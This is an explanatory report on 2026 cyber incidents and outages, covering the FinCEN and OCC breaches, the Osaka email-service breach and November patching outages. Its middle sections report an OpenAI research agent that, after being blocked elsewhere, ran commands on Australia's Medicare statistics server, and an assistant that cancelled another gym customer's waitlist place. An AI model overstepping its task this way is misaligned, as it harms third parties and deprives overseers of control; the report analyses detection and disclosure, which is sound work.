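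That coincidence isn't very surprising, because so many federal agencies were dealing with intrusions in 2026 that some announcements would fall on the same day by chance. Greig and Markovic between them list cyber incidents at the FBI, the federal bankruptcy courts and the departments of Defense, Transportation, Justice, Agriculture and Homeland Security. Even if the intruder were proven to have used Artex, this would be a case of AI helping a human attacker, which is quite different from what happened at Hugging Face. Investigators would still have to work out which phases the software had handled.

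The Treasury's history also suggests explanations for the FinCEN intrusion that don't require AI. A breach of the department in December 2024 began with remote support software from the company BeyondTrust, according to The Stack's *Department of Treasury declares major incident over OCC breach*. The intruders reached computers used by Janet Yellen, then the Treasury secretary, and prosecutors later charged twelve Chinese nationals. Greig brought up this history because nobody had claimed responsibility for the FinCEN intrusion. It makes a Chinese state-backed group a reasonable suspect, but ordinary criminals would also like to know whom the banks have reported. Many attackers now use AI, so it would not be surprising if this intruder had used it for something, but that is a guess based on attackers in general.

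It is also unconfirmed whether Leiserson named the breach as one of his three incidents. The news was eight days old when he testified, and the breach fits his worry about weakened institutions, but several other federal breaches that autumn could also fit the timing and that worry.

### The regulators' answers on December 1

The heads of the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA and the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision appeared before the House Financial Services Committee on December 1. They were there to answer for their own agencies, and none of them runs FinCEN. Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, raised the public's growing anxiety about cyberattacks and asked whether government databases of sensitive information might be next.

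Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, gave the most concrete answer of the four. His agency had recently hired a new chief information security officer and a technology chief from the banking industry, and it was turning a "critical eye" on its "public-facing portals". He also told Sessions that the OCC can draw on the Treasury's cybersecurity resources because it is a bureau of the department. That offers limited reassurance, since FinCEN is also a Treasury bureau.

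The OCC had good reason to look at its online portals, because on the evening of February 25, 2026, an outside researcher told the agency about a vulnerability affecting one of them, BankNet, and related systems. The OCC (2026) reported that it had fixed the flaw the next day, that the researcher had tested the repair, and that it had found no sign that anyone else had accessed confidential bank information. The disclosure went smoothly, but it depended on the flaw being found by someone who wanted to help.

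Hackers broke into an administrator's account at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and monitored about 103 bank regulators' emails for more than a year, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2025). Bloomberg based its report on two unnamed people and a draft letter to Congress. A Microsoft security team alerted the OCC on February 11, 2025, and the OCC confirmed the activity the next day. CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident* reported that, according to the same draft letter, the intruders had access to more than 150,000 emails going back to May 2023.

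The OCC gave public notice on February 26, about two weeks after Microsoft's warning. It classified the breach as a major incident only after reading enough of the stolen messages to see that they contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances, and it reported that conclusion on April 8. The delay is partly understandable, because no one can judge how serious a theft of emails is without reading them. But the banks whose finances were in those emails had the strongest interest in an early warning, and they had no control over the timing.

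FinCEN issued its breach notice six days after the first filing trouble, compared with two weeks for the OCC, but it may not have been as quick as that suggests. The OCC's two weeks are counted from discovery, and nobody outside FinCEN knows when it discovered its intruder or how long the intruder had been there. If FinCEN also learned of its breach from an outside company, that would reveal more about the government's ability to detect intrusions than the speed of the announcement does.

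Regulators had already made some changes in response to banks' worries. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC promised to notify banks of breaches that threaten to expose information used in examinations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) also described reviewing the most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government computers. This is a sensible defense against any attacker, human or AI, because the agency has no copy to steal. But it can't do much for FinCEN, whose job is to gather such files in one place. The July pledge also covers only bank examinations, and FinCEN is not a party to it.

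The other three officials spoke more generally on December 1. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the central bank "vigilant". She said it works closely with the financial sector to understand how firms are using AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities, and spends a lot of time with banks and other agencies keeping up with new threats. Kevin Warsh had similarly told senators at his confirmation hearing to lead the Federal Reserve, after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, that the bank needed to be proactive about cyber risks from AI. John Crews, the NCUA's chairman, said his agency's cyber audits had "gone well" and that its proposed budget for fiscal 2027 included substantial new investment in cybersecurity. Travis Hill, chairman of the FDIC, said his agency was very focused on changing threats and protecting its systems.

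These answers are hard to assess because they mostly describe attention and spending. An agency could sincerely believe it is vigilant and still have an intruder reading its email, as the OCC did for more than a year. More useful answers would have included how long each agency takes to notice an intruder in a drill, or how many of its last few incidents it found without outside help.

Before the questioning began, Maxine Waters of California, the committee's senior Democrat, expressed doubt about how seriously the Trump administration's financial regulators take cyber threats. She singled out FinCEN, saying that "the same agency tasked with catching financial criminals became the victim of one". Investigators have not established that the intruder was a financial criminal, and it could as easily be a foreign spy. Waters blamed a rollback of guardrails, among other factors, and promised that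 from January Congress would no longer "turn a blind eye to cyber threats".

Her broader complaint has some support. FedScoop's *Treasury watchdog finds poor data practices in financial crimes unit* described an earlier report by the Treasury's inspector general, who found that FinCEN had not complied with laws, regulations, directives or governmentwide standards in managing Bank Secrecy Act data. In 2025, Bloomberg's *Trio of Hacks at Treasury Exposes Pattern That Has Banks Nervous* counted three major hacks at the department in five years. It also described how the department lost many of its cybersecurity leaders that year, after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency pushed for departures. Leiserson's complaint about institutions losing the resources they need would apply here whether or not he had FinCEN in mind. But nobody has shown that the missing staff or the poor data practices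 let this intruder in, and until FinCEN explains how the intrusion happened, blaming budget cuts calls for as much caution as blaming AI.

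## Other intrusions of 2026 carried out by AI or with its help

Nobody outside the investigation knows whether AI had any part in the FinCEN breach. Two other intrusions of 2026 have firmer reputations as AI incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent doing ordinary research broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November, hackers broke into an email service that the Japanese city of Osaka relied on. US coverage soon associated that breach with AI-powered attacks on Japan, but its reputation as an AI incident is mostly undeserved.

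Nobody has confirmed that either intrusion was one of Leiserson's three incidents. Comparing them is still useful because who knows the facts depends on whether the intruder was a runaway agent or a criminal using AI tools.

### The agent and the Medicare portal

Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, publishes figures about the scheme on a public website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), OpenAI's research team had asked an agent to use the internet to research public spending on medicine.

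Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, in a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (still June 18 in the United States) and retrieved both public and non-public data.

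OpenAI later described the method in an email to Services Australia. A visitor to a portal like this normally requests data, such as last year's spending on one type of treatment, and the server looks it up. The agent found a way to send instructions through the same public interface, without an account or password, and have the server carry them out.

The agent could then list files and read parts of the server's internal program files and settings. It also created a small test file and read it back, which did no damage but showed that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it. A human intruder who planned to return would probably run the same check before planting anything more useful.

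In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was slightly more guarded, saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The harm was small largely because the portal holds what Coker describes as non-sensitive information. The agent had just tried to get non-public medical data from another agency, so there is little reason to think it would have stayed out of a more sensitive system with the same flaw.

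*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) counts four Australian government systems, including Medicare, that an OpenAI model reached. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) describes the other three only as potentially compromised. OpenAI's public apology referred to models and websites in the plural, so this was probably more than a single lapse by a single agent.

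The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, while the Medicare agent had an ordinary research task. The Medicare breach did far less damage, but it is more worrying in one respect, because it can't be explained by a company asking its models to hack. It is more like the episode in May, when an agent filling in a spreadsheet tried to break through a server. In both cases, the agent was blocked from some data and treated getting past the block as part of its task.

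### Why the government learned of it in September

Services Australia heard about the break-in almost twelve weeks after it happened, and the public two weeks after that.

| Stage | Dates (2026, eastern Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not noticed the breach | June 19 to August 12 | 54 at most |
| OpenAI knows, the government does not | August 12 to September 10 | 29 at least |
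| OpenAI's email waits for a reader | September 10 to 11 | 1.5 |
| Services Australia checks the flaw | September 11 to 15 | 4 |
| Word reaches the prime minister's office | September 15 to about 19 | 4 |
| The government knows, the public does not | About September 19 to 24 | 5 |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age reports that the review covered "billions" of runs and that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. If nobody at Hugging Face had caught the intruder and raised the alarm in July, OpenAI might not have gone looking, and Australia might never have found out.

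The next four weeks are harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But the message it sent on September 10 was only five paragraphs long and named one affected statistics page and one data file. OpenAI could presumably have written most of it in August.

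For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way to run commands on a government server, while the server's owner did not. The flaw was still there during that time, so anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI had moved faster in July, when it told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory within a day or so of finding it.

Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Guardian reporting that Bot Mutiny summarizes.

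The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, at an address Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day, but they missed the email on the 10th and opened it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday the 11th.

The way OpenAI presented the news probably caused more delay than the inbox did. The email was about a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it as one. After the weekend, staff began testing whether the flaw was real, and the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". A careful reader could have seen that the email also described a break-in, since it listed what the model had read and written. But staff who think they are dealing only with a flaw will check and fix it, and may not think to preserve the logs or warn other agencies.

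Services Australia confirmed the flaw on September 15 and told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that runs the country's cyber security center. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it about four days later. By Bot Mutiny's account, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. OpenAI had already offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its original email.

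The tabled messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. The fear was reasonable, because OpenAI had known about the breach for longer and understood it better, so the government depended on it for both the facts and the timing of the announcement.

### "Unacceptable" and "a new kind of cyber incident"

Albanese made the breach public on September 24, Australian time, at a press conference in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. He called the situation "unacceptable" and criticized the delay and OpenAI's use of a general mailbox. According to Hollingworth, Albanese told Altman he was disappointed and described the hack in a speech at the UN. A day before the press conference, Altman had told the UN Security Council that the world needs strong standards for AI safeguards.

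Albanese ordered an urgent review of how Australia responds to cyber incidents involving AI. He also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offense and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

OpenAI's description of the breach changed during September. In the September 10 email, it wrote that its model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, wording that could also describe helpful security research. A spokesperson then told the BBC that the company had learned of the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity". By September 28, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company was apologizing for access that its models "were not authorised" to have and for its handling of the response. It called the event "a new kind of cyber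 incident" and offered to help Australia work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such behavior.

The apology is clear, but the claim of novelty is only partly right. Flaws that let strangers run commands on a web server are old, and so are companies that take too long to admit what happened. The new part is that the intruder was an AI whose owner meant no harm and did not know about the intrusion for nearly eight weeks. OpenAI is not a neutral adviser on how quickly developers should have to disclose such incidents, though it knows more than most governments about what a disclosure could contain.

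### A place on a gym's waiting list

Information Age calls the Medicare breach the first incident of its kind in Australia. That may be right for government systems, but the Australian broadcaster ABC had already reported a much smaller case on August 10. An AI assistant whose user wanted a place in a gym class reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

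According to TechSpot, the assistant told its user, Andrew, that it had tried cancelling the first person's place on the list and "it actually went through", which moved Andrew from fourth to third. Andrew asked it to put the other person back, and it replied that it couldn't.

The next day ASD (2026) published a notice about the case, warning that agents may find shortcuts or loopholes to reach an objective. By the day after that, OpenAI had an internal record of an agent breaking into an Australian government website. ASD didn't hear of the Medicare breach for another five weeks.

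The gym case weakens the explanation that the Medicare breach happened because OpenAI had left off the safeguards its customers get. Those safeguards probably help a great deal, but Andrew's assistant was running an ordinary errand for a member of the public, and it still tested a way to interfere with someone else's booking by actually doing it.

### The breach at Osaka

Osaka is Japan's third-largest city, with 2.8 million residents. A company called TKC maintains the city's online platform for administrative services. TKC used an email distribution service from another company, Arara, and the hackers entered Arara's service, according to Greig (2026) in *City of Osaka warns of data breach impacting 1 million*.

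The breach exposed more than a million email addresses from Osaka's platform, those of everyone who had received a message from it between July and the end of October. Arara said that the attack, on November 2, had exposed 77 million addresses in total from nearly 400 customers, including the games company Sega. The hackers also used Arara's service to send millions of malicious emails that appeared to come from credit card companies and banks. The city warned residents about suspicious messages and urged them not to open links or attachments.

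Greig reports no finding by the city, TKC or Arara that the attackers used AI. The description of the breach as an AI attack seems to have come from Washington. In their November 17 letter calling for stronger national defenses, Senators Cantwell and Rounds cited AI-powered intrusions in Japan, according to Greig and Smalley. By the article's account, the senators were referring to Japan in general, but the news outlet linked the words "cyber intrusions in Japan" to the earlier report on Osaka. A reader who follows the link will naturally conclude that the senators had called the Osaka breach an AI attack. FedScoop's link to the FinCEN notice created the same impression in much the same way.

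A second source of confusion is a different breach connected with Osaka, which did raise a suspicion of AI. On October 14 hackers attacked a company that processes trading orders for IwaiCosmo Securities, an Osaka brokerage, and exposed the names and email addresses of 4,975 of its clients. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Кибератака привела к утечке личных данных половины полицейских Японии* (2026), relaying Japan's Kyodo news agency, reports that the attackers are believed to have used AI, but doesn't say who believes this or why. The suspicion is therefore hard to assess, and it doesn't extend to Arara.

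The evidence of AI use is better for the wave as a whole. A study that Japan's national computer emergency team published in October found evidence that attackers had used AI to scan for known vulnerabilities before attacks in the country. Mihoko Matsubara, chief cybersecurity strategist at the telecom company NTT, told Greig that the recent breaches appear to involve tools such as Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese-made intrusion platform Artex, which reporters had linked to the CIA breach. In November the FBI issued an urgent warning about a Chinese tool of this type, which attackers had used dozens of times in Japan, South Korea and the United States. Matsubara argued, however, that AI does not account for every breach in the wave.

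*Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) cites experts who say AI agents and freely available hacking tools have made it easier to exploit Japan's outdated systems and get past the language barrier. Foreign gangs used to struggle to write a Japanese email that a Japanese reader would trust, but a language model can now write one in seconds. Tom Kellermann of TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro, attributes many of the attacks to established Russian-speaking groups such as LockBit and Qilin, which were extorting companies long before these tools worked well.

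This gives some reason to think that AI played a part at Arara. If many of the attackers in Japan that autumn were using AI, the people who broke into Arara may well have been among them, perhaps using it only to polish their fake bank messages. But a person can also copy a real bank's email without AI. The attackers may instead have broken in through an unpatched server, since about two weeks earlier companies across Japan were rushing to protect themselves from newly revealed flaws in PHP, a common programming language for websites. Nobody has reported that this happened at Arara either. Because the cause of the breach has not been published, "AI-powered" is too strong a description of it.

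The Osaka breach more clearly illustrates the risk that comes with suppliers. The IwaiCosmo clients lost their data through a company that handled the brokerage's orders. In another October case, hackers broke into Arcadia, a company that supplies disaster information, and probably exposed about 125,000 records of police officers and staff in 22 of Japan's 47 prefectures, according to Kommersant. The same breach exposed some 16,000 addresses of residents who had signed up for emergency alerts. In each case, the hackers entered one organization and a different one had to apologize to the public. Osaka was two companies away from the server logs that might show what the intruders did.

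Matsubara said that October accounted for 58% of the incidents reported in Japan so far in 2026, and that thieves had taken about 380 million pieces of personal data over the year. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi responded in early November by committing about $62 million in emergency funds, and her government urged companies to report attacks more quickly.

### Who can notice, stop and report each kind

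When an agent oversteps an ordinary task, the person or company running it is in the best position to notice. OpenAI's August review shows that the company had kept usable records of the Medicare run, including which files the agent had read. Services Australia had much less information. The agent entered through an interface meant to receive requests from strangers, and the agency's 24-hour security operations center had apparently raised no alarm before the email arrived.

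Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that the biggest lesson was how long both sides took to detect the breach. That is fair, but OpenAI was better placed to detect it. OpenAI knew which agents it was running and had their instructions, while the agency would have had to pick out a few odd requests among the ordinary ones. Victims can sometimes notice a break-in, as Hugging Face did, but the two that Anthropic first reached about break-ins by its own models had not. But an operator's records are little use if nobody reads them in time, and OpenAI was late to notice even the Hugging Face attack.

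A criminal who runs an AI can see what it does but won't report it, so the victim has to work from the effects, such as a stolen file or a flood of fake emails. A company that sees a great deal of internet traffic may detect more. Sandra Joyce, Google's vice president for threat intelligence, gave a House subcommittee an example in June (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Criminals had used AI to find a zero-day, and Google noticed and told the software's maker, which patched the flaw before the criminals could use it on a large scale. The maker of the AI model may also see misuse if the criminal is a paying customer, but not if the criminal has downloaded the model and runs it privately.

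Stopping a runaway agent is easy in principle, because its operator wants it stopped and can end the run or cut off its internet access. Stopping it before it does damage is harder. Andrew learned what his assistant had done almost at once and objected, but the cancellation was already final. A rule that the assistant must ask before changing anyone else's booking would have helped him more than any amount of monitoring afterwards.

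A criminal running an AI won't shut it off to help the victim. The model's maker can close the account, which is worth doing, but Artex's users can then move to another model. The owner of the system under attack has to do most of the work of stopping the attack. In Osaka, Arara owned the system, so the city could only wait for Arara to act.

The difference is greatest in reporting. From August 12, OpenAI could have told Australia when and how its agent got in, what it read and what it had been asked to do. Services Australia could have reported none of this because it didn't know anything had happened. A law that requires only victims to report, as CIRCIA broadly does, would have produced no report on the Medicare breach before September. Leiserson's proposal to get CIRCIA working would help much more with a breach like Osaka's, where the victims knew they had lost data and could say roughly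 how much.

Even then, the victims' reports would contain little about AI. Osaka could count the exposed addresses, and Arara could describe what its own logs contained. But if the intruders used a model, only they and perhaps its maker know what they asked it to do. A government that wants to know how often criminals use AI will have to combine many partial reports, and it should expect some of them to contain victims' guesses.

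The operator of a runaway agent knows far more, but embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit give them reason to keep quiet. OpenAI did eventually report itself to Australia, but it is less clear that millions of ordinary users would report something small, particularly when the agent's overreach helped them. Andrew at least tried to undo what his assistant had done. The person who had been first on the gym's waiting list could not have known that an AI was responsible.

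## The technology outages of November 2026

In the week before November 18, 2026, four large systems failed with no sign of an intruder, unlike the incidents at Hugging Face, Medicare, FinCEN and Osaka, where someone or something got into a system without permission. Microsoft's Outlook email and Teams meeting services went down worldwide. JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble getting into their accounts. The US government halted departures at airports across the country. A classified network went down at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *Inside the secret briefings* (Ibbetson, 2026), published in the Daily Mail, lists all four.

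Several members of Congress blamed AI anyway, but indirectly, arguing that it was finding so many software flaws that operators were breaking their own systems in the rush to fix them. Some evidence supports this for the banks and the NSA. There is much less for Microsoft, and almost none for the halt to air travel, the only one of the four outages with a detailed public explanation.

It is unconfirmed which outage Leiserson presented on December 2. He chose his cases to illustrate the challenges facing cybersecurity, and an outage that followed a rushed security patch would have done that better than the halt to air travel, which followed a router installation. The halt to air travel may seem the more obvious guess because it was so disruptive and because a Senate subcommittee was questioning the transportation secretary about it that same day.

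### The ground stop of November 13

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, November 13, a network that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depends on became unstable at 17 of the 22 centers that guide planes between airports. Controllers had gaps in their radar and communications. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps planes from taking off. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

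The nationwide ground stop was the longest since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 canceled flights that day but said the ground stop had not caused all of them, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, later told Congress that more than 4,000 planes had landed without incident after the order.

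The public explanation kept changing for almost three weeks. Unnamed sources first told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Boggs's *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (2026) reported that on November 14, Duffy blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance. (A router directs data from one part of a network to another.) Two days later, officials were still considering a faulty router, user error and an installation problem. The FAA also traced the trouble to a flood of data from two sites (Halldale Group, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026).

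L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the network, gave a more specific account on November 30. It said that two types of router were incompatible, that a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fiber had made the problem worse, and that the network had received more messages than it could handle. On December 2, Duffy told the Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had misconfigured a router it was installing in El Dorado, Arkansas, and that this had created a "loop of data", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*, an Associated Press report.

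In a typical loop, one router passes a message to a neighbor, which sends it back directly or through other routers, so the message never arrives. If the routers also copy the message to other neighbors on each pass, the traffic multiplies until the network has little capacity for anything else. Radar data and controllers' calls then arrive late or not at all, even though the radar and radios are working.

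The words "incompatible" and "misconfigured" in the accounts from Duffy and L3Harris may describe the same mistake, since two router models that each work properly alone can still need careful settings to work side by side. But the accounts assign blame differently. L3Harris has asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, which implies that the product needs fixing, while Duffy called the failure "our vendor's error". Duffy also says that L3Harris failed to hand over its installation logs. The company replies that FAA officials began reading them at its headquarters on November 14.

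Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, asked why anyone was doing upgrade work on a busy Friday afternoon. Duffy answered that his department had considered El Dorado a very remote site where the work would have little or no effect on national airspace. Although El Dorado is geographically remote, its router was on the same network as everyone else's. Anyone planning a change needs to know what a device is connected to, because its distance from the nearest big airport is a poor guide to what the change could affect.

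Duffy also said that the technicians in El Dorado were not adequately equipped to monitor the network. He accepted that the FAA had not overseen the contractor properly, and said it had been hard to find people with the right skills, as ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reported. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told him that contractors need supervision "every step of the way".

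Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including what it tested and disclosed before installing the router. L3Harris says it welcomes the investigation. Both sides have a lot at stake, since the company has a contract to protect and Duffy has nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA, to $50 billion.

### What officials told the House on November 18

Five days after the ground stop, the House Homeland Security Committee held its annual hearing on threats to the country. The witnesses were Mullin, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia. All three said there was no evidence that a cyberattack played any part in the outages.

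Clayton described the outages as "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He acknowledged that the timing raised questions and said the public should ask them. The officials attributed the outages to routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*).

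The administration's statements differed in strength. Clayton limited his to "what we know today". Mullin was "98% confident" that no adversary had hacked the systems, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the strongest statement, saying there was "no reason to believe at all" that the outages were linked. Clayton's was the most sensible, since the ground stop had happened only five days earlier and its explanation was still changing. But part of his statement ruled out only coordinated or state-sponsored attacks. All three witnesses said they had found no evidence of malicious activity, which is more useful because it covers other kinds of attack too.

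James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, disputed Clayton's description of the outages as "unrelated". He told the witnesses that the outages were "not coincidences" and were related to cybersecurity, because attacks were increasing rapidly and everyone was "frantically patching systems". Mullin responded to a broader complaint that the administration wasn't giving the public clear answers. He pointed to the planes that had landed safely, which addressed safety but didn't explain why the network failed.

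Officials called the patching "routine", which makes it odd that so many important systems failed within a week of each other. If it was frantic, as Walkinshaw said, they were playing down a change that the public might want to know about. Clayton did tell the committee that the rate of patching and upgrading was increasing, which he attributed to "advancements in compute, and in applications". He came close to naming AI, but neither he nor the other witnesses said that AI had found the flaws behind the patches. Starks (2026) noted the omission in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*.

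Members of both parties also pressed Mullin to hire more people at CISA. The agency lost staff to cuts in 2025 and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since President Trump returned to office. Mullin said CISA could still do its job thanks to "new technology that has come in", but he did not say what the technology was. CISA could not have prevented a bad router installation in Arkansas, but the agency would matter more if the real cause were a nationwide rush to patch, because someone would then have to tell thousands of operators which patches can wait.

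### How a patch can stop a working system

Most ways a patch can go wrong have little to do with mistakes by its author. A bank's payment system is a good example.

Suppose the bank's payment program is twenty years old and connects to a newer server using an old form of encryption. Someone discovers that the old encryption is unsafe, so the server's maker issues a patch that removes it. The bank installs the patch, which works as intended, and payments stop because the old program has no other way to connect. Nobody had written down that the program depended on the old encryption, and the person who set it up may have retired. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with aging systems like this as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

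The bank can test the patch on a copy of its systems, but the test may miss faults because the copy is usually smaller and simpler than the real system. It may leave out the old payment program, or handle a hundred transactions an hour when the real system handles a million. Some faults appear only under a full load, or only at the end of the month when a particular job runs. A bank with six weeks can wait for the end of the month, but one that expects attackers within two days tests the most common functions and installs the patch without knowing whether the rest will work.

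A cautious operator also installs a patch in stages. It might start with 1% of its servers, wait a day, then patch the next 10%. If payments fail on the first group, the other servers can take over the work and few customers notice. Installing the patch everywhere at once fixes the vulnerability sooner, but any mistake then affects every server.

Installing patches too quickly can cause an outage even when the patches have no faults. Many patches require a restart, after which a server must log in again, fetch its settings and reload its data, all of which depend on other servers. A few restarts in an hour add little load, but several thousand at once can overwhelm the login server, and then none of the restarting servers can start properly. Their repeated attempts add to the load. A congressional official gave the Washington Sun a similar explanation of the November outages, saying that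 operators were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

Removing a bad patch can be difficult. The new version may have converted the bank's data into a form that the old version can't read. The fault may also have cut the connection engineers would use to repair it, so that someone has to drive to the building. Undoing an ordinary upgrade only means losing a new feature for a while, but removing a security patch brings back the original flaw, which attackers may by then have found by studying the patch.

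The ground stop happened in much the same way, though it did not involve a security patch. L3Harris was connecting new equipment to an old system, people disagree about how well it tested the change, and the fault spread well beyond El Dorado, the one site where the work was taking place. Starting with one site seemed cautious, but installing in stages helps only if a failure in the first stage doesn't spread.

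### Whether AI was an indirect cause

On November 17, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI was involved in the outages. He said AI finds vulnerabilities so quickly that companies and agencies are under pressure to patch them all immediately, which strains systems that were not built to change that quickly.

AI adds to the pressure here by finding the flaw and by making the operator worry that an attacker with a similar model will soon find it too. Without that worry, the operator could wait until the next scheduled repair to fix a flaw that only a friendly researcher knows about.

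It is plausible that AI has increased the number of flaws people find, and Clayton testified that patching had sped up. But there is little evidence that a hurried patch for a flaw found by AI caused any particular outage. The evidence varies a good deal among the four outages.

| Outage | What is known about the cause | Evidence that flaws found by AI were behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | L3Harris and Duffy describe a router problem during upgrade work | None in either account |
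| Banks | Bank executives privately blamed rushed patches, according to unnamed sources | The same private statements |
| NSA classified network | NSA officials privately blamed rushed patches, according to unnamed sources | The same private statements |
| Microsoft Outlook and Teams | Clayton's general description of maintenance and technical changes | Mainly inference from the general rise in patching |

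The evidence about the banks and the NSA comes from the Washington Sun. Three people familiar with lawmakers' private conversations with bank executives and NSA officials told the newspaper that patches for flaws found by AI had gone out so fast that they temporarily overwhelmed the systems. This account deserves some weight because the executives and officials were in a position to know what their own staff had installed, and misleading Congress in a private briefing would be risky.

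The account is still secondhand, and its original sources have an interest in it, since urgently fixing a dangerous flaw is a much more flattering explanation for an outage than botched maintenance. The report, as Ibbetson summarized it, also doesn't identify any patch or the flaw it was meant to fix. A reasonable reading is that hurried patching probably contributed to the outages at some of the banks and at the NSA, but that nobody outside can tell how much of the hurry was due to AI.

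The case is weaker for Microsoft. The people who reportedly briefed Congress were bankers and NSA officials, who are at most Microsoft customers and might not know why its services failed. Microsoft issues many patches, but an ordinary upgrade can also break a company's email service.

The ground stop is a poor example of the theory, although Starks includes it among the outages that lawmakers were discussing. L3Harris was installing a router and had already moved more than 70% of the planned connections from copper to fiber. Congress had given the FAA $12.5 billion in 2025 to overhaul air traffic control. This was a modernization project with a long schedule, and there is no sign that anyone brought the work forward because of a security flaw. The early report of a network "update" may have encouraged the theory, since people use the word for both security patches and ordinary upgrades.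 Linking the ground stop to AI would require new evidence from the inspector general, such as a record that L3Harris was replacing the old routers early because of a vulnerability.

The "consensus" in Starks' headline is also less impressive than it sounds, because lawmakers who hear the same briefings will tend to draw the same conclusions. Warner, Walkinshaw and Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, broadly agreed with one another. Himes, the most careful of the three, said it was "possible" that faster discovery and patching could cause more frequent outages, but he also called the breakneck pace of patching vital.

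Clayton and Walkinshaw could both be right about whether the outages were connected. A general rush to patch could make separate outages more likely even if none caused another, just as icy roads make separate car crashes more likely. Clayton was answering people who feared that one attacker was behind everything, and "unrelated" was a fair answer to them. It was less helpful to Walkinshaw, who was asking about a shared condition that might have made all the outages more likely.

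Chance may also explain part of the cluster. Large organizations had outages long before AI could find flaws, and after a failure grounded the nation's flights, reporters and the public were bound to pay more attention to the next one. The ground stop seems to have been a separate mishap. Without it, the week would still have been bad, with an email outage, some trouble at banks and a failure on a network few people ever see, but it would probably not have led to talk of a coordinated attack.

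The operators could settle most of this fairly easily. Organizations of this size normally record changes to important systems, and those records should include which patch they installed before the failure, when its maker released it, and which tests they skipped to save time. Software makers often credit whoever found a flaw, including when the finder used AI. Publishing even a summary for each outage would be far more informative than further statements about maintenance. The NSA has good reasons not to publish much about a classified network, but it could give the details to the intelligence committees.

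### Why the first hours are so confusing

When the FAA's network became unstable, a controller would have seen radar and communications dropping in and out. An attacker could produce the same effect with a denial-of-service attack, which sends a system so much traffic that it can't do its normal work. A flood of data from two sites fits that description quite well. It differs from an attack in why the data was sent, which nobody could tell from a radar screen.

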